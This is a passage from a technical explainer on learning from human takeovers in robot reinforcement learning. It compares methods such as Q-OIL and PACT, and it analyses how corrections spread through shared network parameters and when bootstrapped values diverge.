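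The robot's action at the moment of a takeover was hardly worse than its actions at other times. Takeovers differed in that the value of the state had levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps. People intervened when progress stalled, not in response to one bad action. This helps with RLIF's motionless robot, which people would probably interrupt. But RLIF penalises a single step that may be no worse than the steps around it, so bootstrapping has to carry the penalty back to where the trouble began.

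Stalled progress is still a weak predictor of when people are in control. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that tends to intervene when value has risen too little over a recent window. On new data, it predicted 61% of the moments when people were in control, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct. A supervisor that reacts to the quality of the current action, as in the RLIF simulations, predicted 45% of those moments, and 11% of its predictions were correct.

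People often steered the robot poorly during takeovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues divide the number of steps to the goal after an action by the number after the best action, so 1 is perfect. Takeover actions averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for demonstrations of the whole task. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal than when they began. The person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8–69.9% of corrections, so labels of +1 for the person's action and −1 for the robot's would often have been reversed.

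These scores depend on the reference critics, which may undervalue a way of doing the task that was rare in their training data, such as grasping an object from the other side. The participants also steered with a 3D mouse while watching two camera views on a screen, and people may well do better when they steer by holding a handle on the robot. Even so, it is risky to assume that whatever a person does in a takeover is right.

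*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) also allows for clumsy takeovers. Its system fits a model of the person's behaviour alongside the robot's policy. According to *BEE* (2026), the system then decides in each state how far to imitate the person and how far to pursue reward. *BEE* objects that a single setting per state can't express that a person got the direction right but the speed wrong.

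### A bonus that does not travel back

Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues built on these findings, treats a takeover as a hint about what to try. It adds a small bonus b to the reward for each step the person controls, which sounds like the +1 reward that taught Peng and colleagues' robots to misbehave. The difference is that Q-OIL trains two critics. The task critic, Q_TD, never sees the bonus:

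L_TD = E[(Q_TD(s, a) − (r + γ E[Q_TD(s′, a′)]))²]

The optimistic critic, Q_Opt, does, but it takes the value of the next state from the task critic:

L_Opt = E[(Q_Opt(s, a) − (r + r_bonus + γ E[Q_TD(s′, a′)]))²]

Here r_bonus is b on takeover steps and 0 elsewhere, and a′ is an action drawn from the robot's policy. The policy learns to choose actions with high Q_Opt values and, to a lesser extent, to copy the person.

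If b = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and the robot has learned to repeat a ten-step rescue, a single critic would add the bonuses up to about 3.3 at the start of the rescue and pass 2.9 back to the last faulty step. Both values are far more than the reward of 1 for delivering the parcel, so the robot would learn to head for the stairwell. With two critics, each of the person's actions gains 0.5 and the last faulty step gains nothing. The bonus can then change which way the robot turns at the top of the stairs without giving it a reason to go there.

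Teegavarapu and colleagues illustrate this with a 20×20 grid, where an agent must get from a fixed start to a fixed goal with help from an unreliable expert. With one critic, the bonus spread to every state the agent had visited and the agent got stuck, but with two, the values rose steadily towards the goal and the agent reached it. They also varied b from 0.01 to 0.5 on three simulated robot tasks. Success fell as b increased when they used one critic, but stayed about the same when they used two.

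They also argue that the bonus fades by itself, because people intervene less as the robot improves and bonus steps become rarer in the training data. In a tabular value function, though, an action that only the person had taken would keep its whole bonus until the robot had repeated the action alone often enough to dilute it. The two critics stop the bonus from spreading through time, but it can still spread to similar states through a network's shared weights.

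On three tasks with a real arm, Q-OIL's success rate was 10–50% higher than the other methods', with almost 30% less human effort. On two harder tasks that required two arms, the comparison method combined imitation of takeovers with reinforcement learning, which is the same as Q-OIL with b = 0.

| Task | Success with Q-OIL | Success without the bonus | Time under human control, with and without |
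| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% | 0% | 18.1% and 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker | 70% | 30% | 10.7% and 23.8% |

The coffee figures come from only ten attempts per method, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

### Finding the faulty stretch

Q-OIL keeps the bonus from reaching the faulty steps but doesn't lower their value. PACT does lower it, and first tries to identify those steps. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same objection to HIL-SERL as Fang and colleagues, that a success after a rescue makes the steps before the rescue look good.

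PACT trains a small network on 20 demonstrations to estimate progress from camera images and the arm's position. A step halfway through a demonstration counts as 0.5. In a successful run with a takeover, the faulty stretch begins at step t_a, where estimated progress drops by more than 0.045 within the next four steps. It ends at step t_r, when estimated progress starts rising steadily again, or just before the takeover if that never happens.

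The size of the penalty comes from the critic's own ranking at the moment of the takeover, in state s_h:

A = max(Q(s_h, a_r) − Q(s_h, a_h), 0)

If the critic values the robot's action above the person's, A is the gap between them. Each step t in the faulty stretch then gets the target

r + γQ(s′, a′) − ω(t)A, where ω(t) = exp(−β(t_r − t)/(t_r − t_a))

With β = 3, the value Liu and colleagues use, the weight ω rises from 0.05 at the start of the stretch to 0.22 in the middle and 1 at the end. If the critic gives "forward" 0.8 and the person's left turn 0.5 at the top of the stairs, A is 0.3, and the targets fall by 0.015, 0.07 and 0.3 at those three points. Once the critic ranks the left turn higher, A is zero and the penalty stops, even if the faulty steps are still overvalued. PACT also trains the policy directly to move towards the person's first action in each takeover and away from its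 own.

Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real arm.

| Average over five tasks | HIL-SERL | PACT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| Share of steps under human control | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Training time | 80.7 minutes | 63.0 minutes |

The gain was largest on the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, where success rose from 10% to 62.5%. On an insertion task, PACT reached 90% success after 30 minutes. It reached 60% without the correction to the critic and 80% without the direct training of the policy, so the correction to the critic contributed more.

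The detector seems to find real mistakes, since the flagged stretches pointed 20 to 28 degrees further from the nearest demonstration than the normal ones did. But it relies on good behaviour always looking like progress. A delivery robot that reverses to let someone pass would appear to be losing progress, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such movements can mislead the detector.

PACT may also overcorrect. On the faulty stretches, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the subsequent discounted reward by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the task. PACT's critic underestimated it by 0.04 to 0.15, and on four of the five tasks it was further off than HIL-SERL's. However, that reward came after a person had rescued the robot. A critic that estimates what the robot could achieve alone should give a lower value, so it is unclear from these figures how much of PACT's underestimate is error.

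### What the steps before a takeover reveal

PACT checks for a drop in progress towards the goal. A more direct approach is to infer from the takeovers how people's opinion of the robot changes before they take over. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, did this with 876 corrections by 120 people, who watched a real robot arm move objects and could stop and redirect it.

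The method turns each correction into pairs of moments and trains a value function to rank one above the other. Wang and Fitzgerald tested two hypotheses about the steps before a takeover. In the first, the person's valuation falls at every step until they intervene. In the second, it rises to a peak and then falls, so the method has to estimate when it peaked. For the steps after a takeover, they compared the corrected path with the robot's planned one, either moment by moment or as a whole.

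Nobody can observe a person's valuation directly, so Wang and Fitzgerald tested the value functions on two other tasks. The first was to infer where the person wanted the object to go, scored by KL divergence, which measures how far the inferred distribution is from the right one. The second was to predict how many seconds remained until the person stepped in. Lower scores are better on both tasks.

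| Source of the ranked pairs | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting the takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before: value falls throughout | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Before: value peaks, then falls | 0.239 | 1.11 s |
| After: compared moment by moment | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| After: compared as a whole | 0.703 | 1.12 s |

The correction itself best predicted what the person wanted, and the steps before it best predicted when the person would intervene. A combination of the best method from each side did well on both tasks, including with people whose corrections it hadn't seen in training. Shuffling the order of the values made most methods worse at predicting the takeover, so the pattern of the values over time mattered as well as their level.

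A value that falls steadily until the takeover fitted better than one with a peak, which is some evidence for spreading blame over several steps before a takeover. Ranking only neighbouring moments worked better than ranking every pair, so a takeover is probably more informative about recent changes than about the whole trip. However, the prediction task favours the steady fall, because a value that falls until the takeover is already close to a countdown. Wang and Fitzgerald also didn't train a robot on these values, so it is unknown whether doing so would improve its behaviour.

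### Where the methods conflict

| Method | Ordinary steps | Faulty steps | The person's steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIL-SERL | Share in the task reward | Share in the task reward | Share in the task reward; training uses them more often |
| Fang and colleagues' method | Get a success label only if no takeover follows | Get no label | Get no success label; the robot copies them |
| Proxy Value Propagation | Gain value if they lead towards a demonstration | Gain value, except for the overridden action (−1) | Get a label of +1 |
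| RLIF | Lose value if they lead unavoidably to a takeover | Lose value, most of all the last one | Get a reward of 0 |
| Res-HIL | Share in the task reward | Pay a penalty that fades with distance | Share in the task reward; the robot copies them |
| Q-OIL | Share in the task reward | Share in the task reward, without any bonus | Get a bonus; the robot copies them a little |
| PACT | Share in the task reward | Pay a penalty if the critic prefers the robot's action | Share in the task reward; the robot moves towards the first one |

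The sharpest conflict is over the steps leading up to a takeover, which gain value under Proxy Value Propagation and lose it under RLIF. Proxy Value Propagation assumes that the person's action solves the problem, so a robot that has learned the action can safely return to the same spot. RLIF assumes that the action may be bad, so the robot should avoid that spot. At the stairwell, whether the approach should gain or lose value depends on how reliably the robot can make the turn. If one attempt in ten ends in a fall, the approach should lose value even though the person was correct to turn left.

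The methods also differ in whether they treat the person's choice of action as evidence. PACT assumes that the person's action should outrank the robot's, and treats any other ranking as an error in the critic. But in Teegavarapu and colleagues' data, the robot's action was at least as good in 30–48% of corrections, and a critic that ranked those actions correctly would trigger PACT's penalty. The damage may be limited, because the penalty applies only to stretches where progress had also dropped, and those steps may warrant it anyway.

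The methods also differ in whether they have a task reward. Q-OIL can leave the faulty steps alone because it will eventually learn from the reward for success that they waste time. RLIF and Proxy Value Propagation learn only from the takeovers, so they have to assign some value to the steps leading up to one, and each depends heavily on its own assumption about people being right.

The experiments don't show which choice is best. When four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, Q-OIL did best, and both HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within 8,000 to 12,000 steps. Yet both had succeeded on real robots in their inventors' experiments. Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods changes with the simulated supervisor, so results from only one simulated supervisor are weaker evidence. PACT and Q-OIL have each beaten HIL-SERL, but on different robots and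 tasks.

The reason for a takeover matters too. Someone who grabs the robot at the top of the stairs has almost certainly noticed a real danger, even if they then steer badly, which is a reason to lower the value of the approach to the stairs and give the steering little weight. Someone who moves the robot aside for a stretcher may steer well, but the robot had done nothing wrong, and a penalty would teach it to avoid a corridor it ought to use. The recorded actions can look the same in both cases.

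## How shared parameters carry a correction to similar states

A table can't apply what the robot learned at one stairwell to another, and it quickly becomes very large. *Trajectory-Initialized Neural Double Q-Routing for Large-Scale Overhead Hoist Transport Systems* (2026) describes a system that routes vehicles around a factory. A table for its map would need about 2.59 million entries. The system instead uses function approximation, computing every value with one neural network of 5,825 parameters, so each update changes values across the whole map.

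### How much one update moves another value

Let V(s) be the output of a network with parameters θ. The gradient ∇V(s) is a list with one number per parameter, showing how fast V(s) rises as that parameter rises. A TD update changes each parameter in proportion to its number in the list:

θ_new = θ + α δ(s) ∇V(s)

The new parameters also change the value of any other state u. If the step is small, the change is roughly the gradient at u multiplied by the change in the parameters:

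V_new(u) − V(u) ≈ ∇V(u) · (θ_new − θ) = α k(u, s) δ(s)

Here k(u, s) = ∇V(u) · ∇V(s) is the tangent kernel. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) derives the rule for Q-learning, where u and s are state-action pairs. In a table, each value has its own parameter, so k is 1 when u and s are the same state and 0 otherwise. The rule then reduces to the ordinary table update.

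The change in value at u divided by the change at s is k(u, s) / k(s, s). The step size and the TD error cancel, so to a first approximation a stronger correction increases all the changes by the same factor.

Actions share parameters too. In the earlier example, a correction cut "forward" at the top of the stairs from 0.8 to 0.2, and "left" stayed at 0.7. If the ratio between the two actions is 0.5, the same correction lowers "left" by 0.3, to 0.4. The robot still turns left, but the best value in that state is 0.4 instead of 0.7.

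### A stairwell, a ramp and a glass corridor

In the simplest kind of function approximation, the value is a weighted sum of features, and the gradient is the list of features. Suppose the robot's camera software detects three features: stripes on the floor that look like the edges of steps, concrete walls, and glass walls. State A is the stairwell where the person caught the robot, state B has stripes and glass walls, and state C is a level corridor with glass walls.

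| State | Stripes | Concrete | Glass | k with A | Change when A falls by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To lower A by 1, the update subtracts 0.5 from the weight on stripes and 0.5 from the weight on concrete. B has stripes but no concrete, so it falls by 0.5, and C has neither, so it doesn't change. The number of time steps between a state and A doesn't affect the update, so B falls immediately even if it is in a building the robot has never entered, and C keeps its value even if it is one step away from A.

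If B is a stairwell in a glass-walled building, the person would want its value to drop, perhaps by more than 0.5. If B is a ramp with anti-slip strips, lowering its value is an error. The update is the same in both cases because the kernel depends on the features, not on why the person intervened.

Suppose B is the ramp, and the person now teaches the robot that the ramp is fine. Training alternates between the two lessons until A is 1 below its original value and B is back where it started. The weights on stripes, concrete and glass have then changed by −1/3, −2/3 and +1/3. The glass corridor C has gained 0.33, although nobody gave feedback about it. A level corridor with concrete walls has lost 0.67, more than the 0.5 it lost after the first correction. The second lesson restored the ramp's value but shifted part of the penalty from the stripes to the concrete. To learn that stairs are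 the problem, the robot needs a feature that separates them from ramps, such as a depth sensor's reading of the drop.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the rule is exact and the kernel never changes when the value function is a weighted sum of features. In a neural network, the gradients depend on the current parameters, so the kernel changes during training and the same correction can spread differently at a later point. The rule also becomes inaccurate when the step is large.

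Very wide networks are an exception. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) show in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* that the kernel stays constant as the layers become infinitely wide, even when the training batches keep changing. They derive a formula for how the values evolve and test it on a small grid world. The order of the batches still affects the final values, so it can matter which of two corrections comes first.

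### Interference and stiffness

The kernel gives the size and direction of a change, but not whether the change is an improvement. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, define the interference between two states as the inner product of the gradients of their losses. With a squared TD error as the loss and the targets held fixed, it is

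ρ(u, s) = δ(u) δ(s) k(u, s)

Positive interference means that an update on s also reduces the error at u, and negative interference means that it increases the error. Suppose stairwell A has a TD error of −1. If B is also a stairwell, with an error of −0.8, the interference is +0.8 and the update reduces both errors. If B is a ramp that the robot slightly undervalues, with an error of +0.2, the interference is −0.2 and the update makes the ramp's value less accurate.

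If the ramp's value was already correct, its TD error is 0, so the interference between losses is also 0, even though the update lowers the ramp's value by 0.5. Interference between losses can therefore miss a correction that makes a correct value wrong. Bengio and colleagues also measure function interference, which is the kernel itself and does detect such a change.

*Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) defines stiffness as the cosine of the angle between the two loss gradients, or just the sign of that cosine. Neither version depends on the gradients' lengths. In the example, the cosine is +0.5 if B is an overvalued stairwell and −0.5 if B is an undervalued ramp.

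Fort and colleagues measured stiffness in image classifiers. One network learned to sort photographs into 100 classes, which the dataset also arranges into groups of five related classes. Although training never used the groups, an update on one image was more likely to help images from other classes in the same group than images from unrelated classes. The results also showed signs of a broader division between living and non-living things. Shared parameters can therefore spread an update to images with related meanings, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a correction to reach all stairwells.

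They also measured the dynamical critical length, their term for the distance between two images at which stiffness averages zero. Higher learning rates shortened this distance. When a network began to overfit, stiffness fell towards zero even between images of the same class.

### Bootstrapped critics spread updates less

Bengio and colleagues asked whether value functions learned by bootstrapping spread updates as widely as networks trained on fixed answers. They used three Atari games (MsPacman, Asterix and Seaquest), with ten runs of each. After an update on one moment of play, they measured how the TD loss changed at moments up to 30 steps earlier or later.

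Some of the networks learned by regression on fixed targets, which were either the returns from recorded games or the values of an agent that had already learned to play. Updating these networks on one moment also reduced the loss at neighbouring moments, especially those within about 10 steps. With Q-learning, this improvement was more than ten times smaller and faded faster with distance. With two of the optimizers, the loss at neighbouring moments rose slightly.

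A further experiment on MsPacman varied λ. The closer λ was to 1, the less the targets relied on the network's own estimates, and the more the gradients of neighbouring moments pointed the same way. A higher λ therefore seems to spread updates more to similar states, as well as carrying a correction back along a trip faster.

Their explanation is that bootstrapping produces TD errors of opposite signs at neighbouring states. Suppose there are no rewards, γ is 1 and the values along a corridor are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Every TD error is +1, so an update that raises one value and its neighbours moves them all in the right direction. If the values are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are just as large but alternate between +1 and −1, and the same update moves about half of the values in the wrong direction. In MsPacman, networks with both strong function interference and frequent changes of sign scored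 much worse than the others.

Low interference also seemed to make networks worse at handling new situations. In another experiment, agents saw a small window of an image and could move the window or guess what the image showed. With enough training data, agents with less function interference tended to have a larger gap between their performance on training images and on new ones (the generalization gap). Image classifiers showed the opposite pattern. The relationship for agents was weak when Bengio and colleagues pooled the results from all training set sizes, so this result is less secure than the one from Atari.

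Proxy Value Propagation regresses toward fixed labels, while RLIF relies on bootstrapping. If the Atari results carry over, a correction should spread to similar states more readily through fixed labels than through bootstrapping. This is only a guess, because Proxy Value Propagation also trains the same network with a TD loss, and Bengio and colleagues did not test human corrections.

### Why TD learning drifts towards a lookup table

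*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to the order in which TD learning fits the parts of a value function. If every state in a long corridor is overvalued by 1, with γ = 0.9 and correct rewards, each target is too high by 0.9, so the TD error is only −0.1. If the states are instead alternately overvalued and undervalued by 1, the target for an overvalued state is too low by 0.9, so its TD error is −1.9. TD learning therefore removes jagged errors much faster than smooth ones.

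Lyle and colleagues prove this for tables by splitting the error into components. Each component has a number μ (an eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities), which is 1 if the component is the same in every state and −1 if it flips sign at every step. After a training time t, the fraction of a component that remains is

exp(−t(1 − γμ))

At γ = 0.9, the alternating component shrinks at a rate of 1.9 and the constant component at 0.1, so the alternating component shrinks 19 times as fast. At γ = 0.99, it shrinks 199 times as fast. If training uses actual returns instead of bootstrapped targets, every component shrinks at the same rate.

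A neural network extends smooth patterns to new states most easily, but under TD learning it learns these patterns last. Early in training, the targets jump from one state to the next, and the network fits them by developing features that separate neighbouring states. The gradients of those states then overlap less, so later updates stay local and the network starts to behave like a lookup table.

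To measure this, Lyle and colleagues made a matrix showing how an update on each state changes the value of every other state. A table stores each state's value separately, so only the diagonal is non-zero and the matrix has full rank. If a single parameter sets all the values, the rank is 1. They call the matrix's approximate rank the update rank. In Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank started low and had risen considerably after 5 million frames of play. Without rewards, there were no sharp changes in value to fit, and the update rank stayed low.

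They also tested agents on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels. Early in training, critics with their own network had the highest update ranks and policy networks had the lowest. So in a robot with separate policy and critic networks, a correction may reach many more situations in the policy than in the critic.

Their remedy is distillation, which trains a fresh network to copy the outputs of the trained one, so the fresh network is never trained on the jagged early targets. In Atari, distilled networks changed their actions less often when noise was added to the image. Networks that copied the old network's actions were more robust than those that copied its values. In ProcGen, distilled policies did clearly better than the originals on new levels of five games.

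Distillation might also spread a correction that has stayed too local. If the robot's critic has become table-like, the correction may have lowered the value of only one stairwell. A new network trained to copy the critic's values would probably give similar-looking stairwells lower values too. It might also lower the values of ramps, because distillation adds no information about what the person meant.

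In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), Lyle describes a related problem, capacity loss, in which networks gradually lose the ability to fit new targets during reinforcement learning. A network may then be less able to fit a correction given late in training, even for the state where the person gave it.

This drift isn't inevitable. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that inaccurate bootstrapped targets can still teach a network useful features. In its setting, a partly trained critic for a later stage of a task provides the targets for an earlier stage that has no rewards. The earlier critic learns features that improve its predictions, even though the later one is still far from accurate. But the proof covers only small networks in specially constructed environments, where the values follow a simple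 quadratic pattern, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Faster learning with less generalization

*Improving Performance in Reinforcement Learning by Breaking Generalization in Neural Networks* (Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues, 2020) raises the opposite concern, that networks generalize too much. One of its tasks is mountain car, the hill-climbing task that Knox and Stone also used. The network receives the car's position and speed, and gives similar values to states where these are close. But the correct values jump in places. A car just fast enough to reach the top will soon be there, while a slightly slower one has to roll back and try again.

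Two methods change only the network's inputs. One divides the car's position and speed into 20 bins each and uses the two bins the car is in as input. The other, tile coding, covers the space of positions and speeds with eight overlapping grids and uses the square the car occupies in each grid. Two nearby states in different bins then no longer have similar inputs.

Ghiassian and colleagues tried both methods with five learning systems, from a plain network to one with most of the standard stabilizing techniques, on mountain car and on swinging up a two-link pendulum. With 30 runs per setting, the networks with recoded inputs usually learned faster and never did worse. They were also less sensitive to the step size. On a version of mountain car where the network only had to predict values, the gradients of different states overlapped less after recoding. The researchers could measure this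 overlap only for prediction, so the link between less interference and faster learning of the task itself is plausible but not proven.

These results seem to contradict those of Bengio and Lyle because the tests were different. Ghiassian and colleagues tested each network on the task it was learning, where it could visit every region many times. It rarely had to estimate the value of an unfamiliar state, and wrong generalizations slowed its learning. The ProcGen tests used levels the agent had never seen, so it had to rely on generalization. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this the generalization dilemma, in which interference makes some estimates worse but also speeds up learning about similar states.

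A delivery robot that stays in one building could likewise receive a code for its current patch of floor. A correction at one stairwell would then hardly change the value estimate for the ramp next to it, but it would also teach the robot very little about the stairwell upstairs.

### Too little and too much at once

A network can be too table-like and still confuse a stairwell with a ramp, because each pair of states has its own kernel value. Suppose a critic has these ratios k(u, s) / k(s, s) with the stairwell where the person caught the robot:

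| Other state | Ratio | What the person would want |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The stairwell upstairs, with darker carpet | 0.05 | Close to 1 |
| A ramp with anti-slip strips | 0.7 | Close to 0 |
| The level floor just before the stairs | 0.8 | Well below 1 |
| A typical office doorway | 0.01 | Close to 0 |

Most places in a building are more like the doorway than the stairwell, so the average ratio is close to zero and the critic looks like a lookup table. Yet the correction barely reaches the other stairwell and lowers the ramp almost as much as the place where the robot went wrong. The update rank can also be high despite this problem. If the stairwell and the ramp are identical to the network and the other 998 of 1,000 states are each independent of all the others, the rank is 999 out of 1,000.

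More sharing among all states would improve the critic's value estimates for the stairwell upstairs but could worsen them for the ramp, and less sharing would do the reverse. The right states need to share features, and whether they do depends on the critic's inputs and on what it has learned from other data.

### What larger critics change

The networks in the older experiments were small by current standards. Ghiassian and colleagues used a single hidden layer of 50 or 100 units, and the Atari networks had five layers. Ghiassian's and Bengio's groups both found that interference under TD learning fell as the networks grew. Bengio's group also linked low interference to poor generalization, so large critics might generalize badly.

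In newer experiments, however, larger critics had lower TD errors on both the training data and held-back transitions. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, trained critics with layers 256 to 4,096 units wide to control simulated bodies, including a crawling humanoid. In small critics, larger training batches reduced the training error but often increased the error on the held-back transitions. Large critics could use much larger batches before this happened.

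Fu and colleagues think that a small critic has to use the same features for states that need different values, so fitting some states makes its values for others less accurate, including states that supply later targets. A large critic can represent these states separately. To test whether the targets were the problem, they trained a second network to copy the main critic's targets without affecting them. When the main critic was small, the second network had a high error on held-out transitions, whatever its size. Enlarging the main critic helped much more than enlarging the second network.

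*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compared TD learning with learning from actual returns. Agents practised moving boxes between adjacent quarters of a grid, then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. This required combining two familiar trips into a new one, which researchers often regard as a particular strength of bootstrapping. Agents that learned from actual returns could also do this, so shared parameters can provide some of the same benefit as bootstrapping. TD learning performed slightly better, but the size of the critic mattered far more than the choice of method. Performance still dropped quickly as the number of boxes grew.

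Low interference therefore does not by itself indicate poor generalization. A large critic can separate states that a small one had to group together and still predict unfamiliar transitions better. Different tests may explain part of the disagreement with the older results, since Fu and colleagues used held-out transitions from the same tasks as the training data, while Bengio and colleagues used entirely new images. The larger critics also had more modern designs, with regularization and shortcut connections between layers, so size may not explain the whole improvement.

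For a robot with a large critic, this suggests that a correction at the stairwell is less likely to lower the value of the ramp by accident. It is less clear whether the correction will reach the stairwell upstairs. Both newer experiments were run in simulation and measured how well finished critics generalize, not how far a single correction spreads. An engineer can check a particular critic by calculating k(u, s) / k(s, s) for a few known stairwells and ramps before applying the correction. This ratio forecasts the effect of one small update, but not the changes that follow when the corrected values enter later targets.

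## How spread through time and spread through parameters amplify each other

Updating a state's value in a network can also change the target for that update, because states share parameters, which doesn't happen in a table. If the target moves away faster than the value approaches it, a small correction keeps growing without any further feedback.

### An update that moves its own target

Suppose the robot's camera counts the stripes on the floor ahead, and the value of a place is the number of stripes multiplied by a single parameter, w. The robot drives from a spot where it sees one stripe, with value w, to a spot where it sees two, with value 2w, and stays there. There are no rewards, so both values should be 0, but a correction elsewhere in the building has left w at −0.1.

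With γ = 0.9, the target for the one-stripe spot is 0.9 × 2w = −0.18, which is below its current value of −0.1. With a step size of 0.1, the TD update is

w ← w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w

The value falls to −0.108, but the target falls to −0.194, so the gap between them widens. If the robot updates only the one-stripe spot, w doubles about every nine updates and is about 1,000 times its original size after 90.

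The example comes from *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996). Their algorithm refits both states' values to their targets in every round, which multiplies w by 6γ/5, so w grows without limit if γ is above 5/6. This growth doesn't happen because the value function is too simple, since setting w to 0 would make both values correct. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues show that if TD learning updates only the first state, w grows without limit for any γ above 1/2.

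Each update at the two-stripe spot shrinks w by 4%, because the target there is 1.8w and the value is 2w. One of these for every update at the one-stripe spot is too few to stop w from growing, since 1.08 × 0.96 is about 1.04, but two are just enough. A robot that learns from every step of its own trips makes many updates at the two-stripe spot, because it stays there. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) shows that TD learning is stable for any weighted sum of features if the data come from the policy whose values it is learning.

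Human takeovers can remove the data that keeps w bounded. If a person always takes over at the two-stripe spot and the software discards the steps under human control, the software uses that spot's value to compute a target on every trip but never updates w from the spot itself.

### Three ingredients and a condition

Sutton and Barto call the combination behind this failure the deadly triad. It consists of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data, which is data from a policy other than the one whose values the system is learning. Removing any one of them fixes the example. With actual returns instead of bootstrapped targets, the target would stay at 0. With a table, the two spots would have separate values. With on-policy data, the two-stripe spot would get enough updates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that deep Q-learning has all three ingredients.

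The tangent kernel shows when the target outruns the value. A small update on state s changes V(s) by αk(s, s)δ and changes the target by γαk(s′, s)δ, where s′ is the next state. The new TD error is therefore

δ_new = δ × [1 − α(k(s, s) − γk(s′, s))]

The error grows if γk(s′, s) is greater than k(s, s). In the example, k(s, s) is 1 and k(s′, s) is 2, so the error grows by 8% per update.

Sharing parameters can amplify a correction even when the values don't diverge. If the kernel stays constant and nothing else updates s′, V(s) eventually changes by δ / (1 − γc), where c is the ratio k(s′, s) / k(s, s). In a table, c is 0, so V(s) changes by δ.

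| Ratio c | Eventual change in V(s) for a TD error of −1, at γ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −1.8 |
| 0.8 | −3.6 |
| 1 | −10 |
| 1.2 | No limit |

Neighbouring patches of corridor often look almost identical, so high ratios are plausible there. The next state's own updates usually prevent the larger changes.

Achiam and colleagues extend the analysis to all state-action pairs at once. To a first approximation, a batch of updates changes the Q values by

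Q_new = Q + αKD(target − Q)

K contains the kernel values, D contains the share of the data that comes from each pair, and the targets contain the bootstrapping, and these three factors multiply one another. Achiam and colleagues prove that the values converge if the step size is small enough and each pair's value depends almost entirely on its own updates. The combined weight of all other pairs can be at most about 5% of the pair's own weight at γ = 0.9, and about 0.5% at γ = 0.99. They call this condition extremely restrictive. It is sufficient but not necessary for convergence, and many networks that violate it learn well.

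They also describe a feedback loop that involves actions missing from the data. If a person always prevents "forward" at the top of the stairs, the data never includes that action, and its value changes only through shared parameters. If updates elsewhere happen to raise it, bootstrapping passes the increase to earlier states, and updates on those states may raise "forward" again. A downward error is less likely to do this because bootstrapping uses the maximum value over actions.

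Their algorithm, PreQN, is designed to cancel the sharing by adjusting the TD errors before each update so that every value in the batch moves the intended fraction of the way to its target. On five simulated control tasks, it performed comparably to two standard algorithms, TD3 and SAC, without the stabilizing techniques they usually use. But it ran more than 50% slower than SAC, and it sometimes diverged with a common type of network. It controls only the values in the batch, so a correction could still change the value of a ramp that wasn't in it.

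### How often values run away

Van Hasselt and colleagues looked for this failure in deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn to play Atari games from the screen. They tried 336 settings on 57 games, with three runs of each. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no correct value could exceed 100 in size. In 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, at least one learned value exceeded that limit.

No run diverged without limit, but values often grew past a million before returning to a plausible range. If the two-state example has a second learnable parameter that shifts the feature, its values also grow at first and then settle at 0. Runs with impossible values tended to play worse, although some played reasonably well because the best action still had the highest value.

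Less bootstrapping made impossible values much less common. With plain Q-learning, they appeared in 94% of runs with one-step targets and 21% with ten-step targets. Larger networks produced them more often than small ones (67% compared with 53%), yet the best-performing runs used larger networks.

Prioritized replay, which trains more often on steps with large TD errors, also raised the rate, from 52% to 77% in its strongest version. With double Q-learning, which uses one network to choose the best next action and another to value it, the rate rose from 2% to 23%. A human correction usually produces a large TD error, so prioritized replay would repeat it often, as HIL-SERL does with takeovers. Repetition makes a correction take effect sooner but moves the training data further from what the robot's own policy would produce.

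### What target networks and replay do to a correction

A target network is an older copy of the value network, used to compute the targets. In the Atari experiments, the systems that used one refreshed it every 2,500 steps. An update can't move its own target until the next refresh. In the two-state example, w still diverges, but more slowly, because it can grow by a factor of at most 1.8 between refreshes instead of doubling every nine updates.

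The delay also applies to changes the person wants. In the corridor of five states, a correction at state 5 affects the target for state 4 only after a refresh, and the target for state 3 only after a second. With one-step targets, the correction takes four refreshes, or 10,000 steps, to start affecting state 1 through bootstrapping. The part that spreads through shared parameters still arrives immediately. Achiam and colleagues suspect that target networks help by giving bad updates time to average out before they spread.

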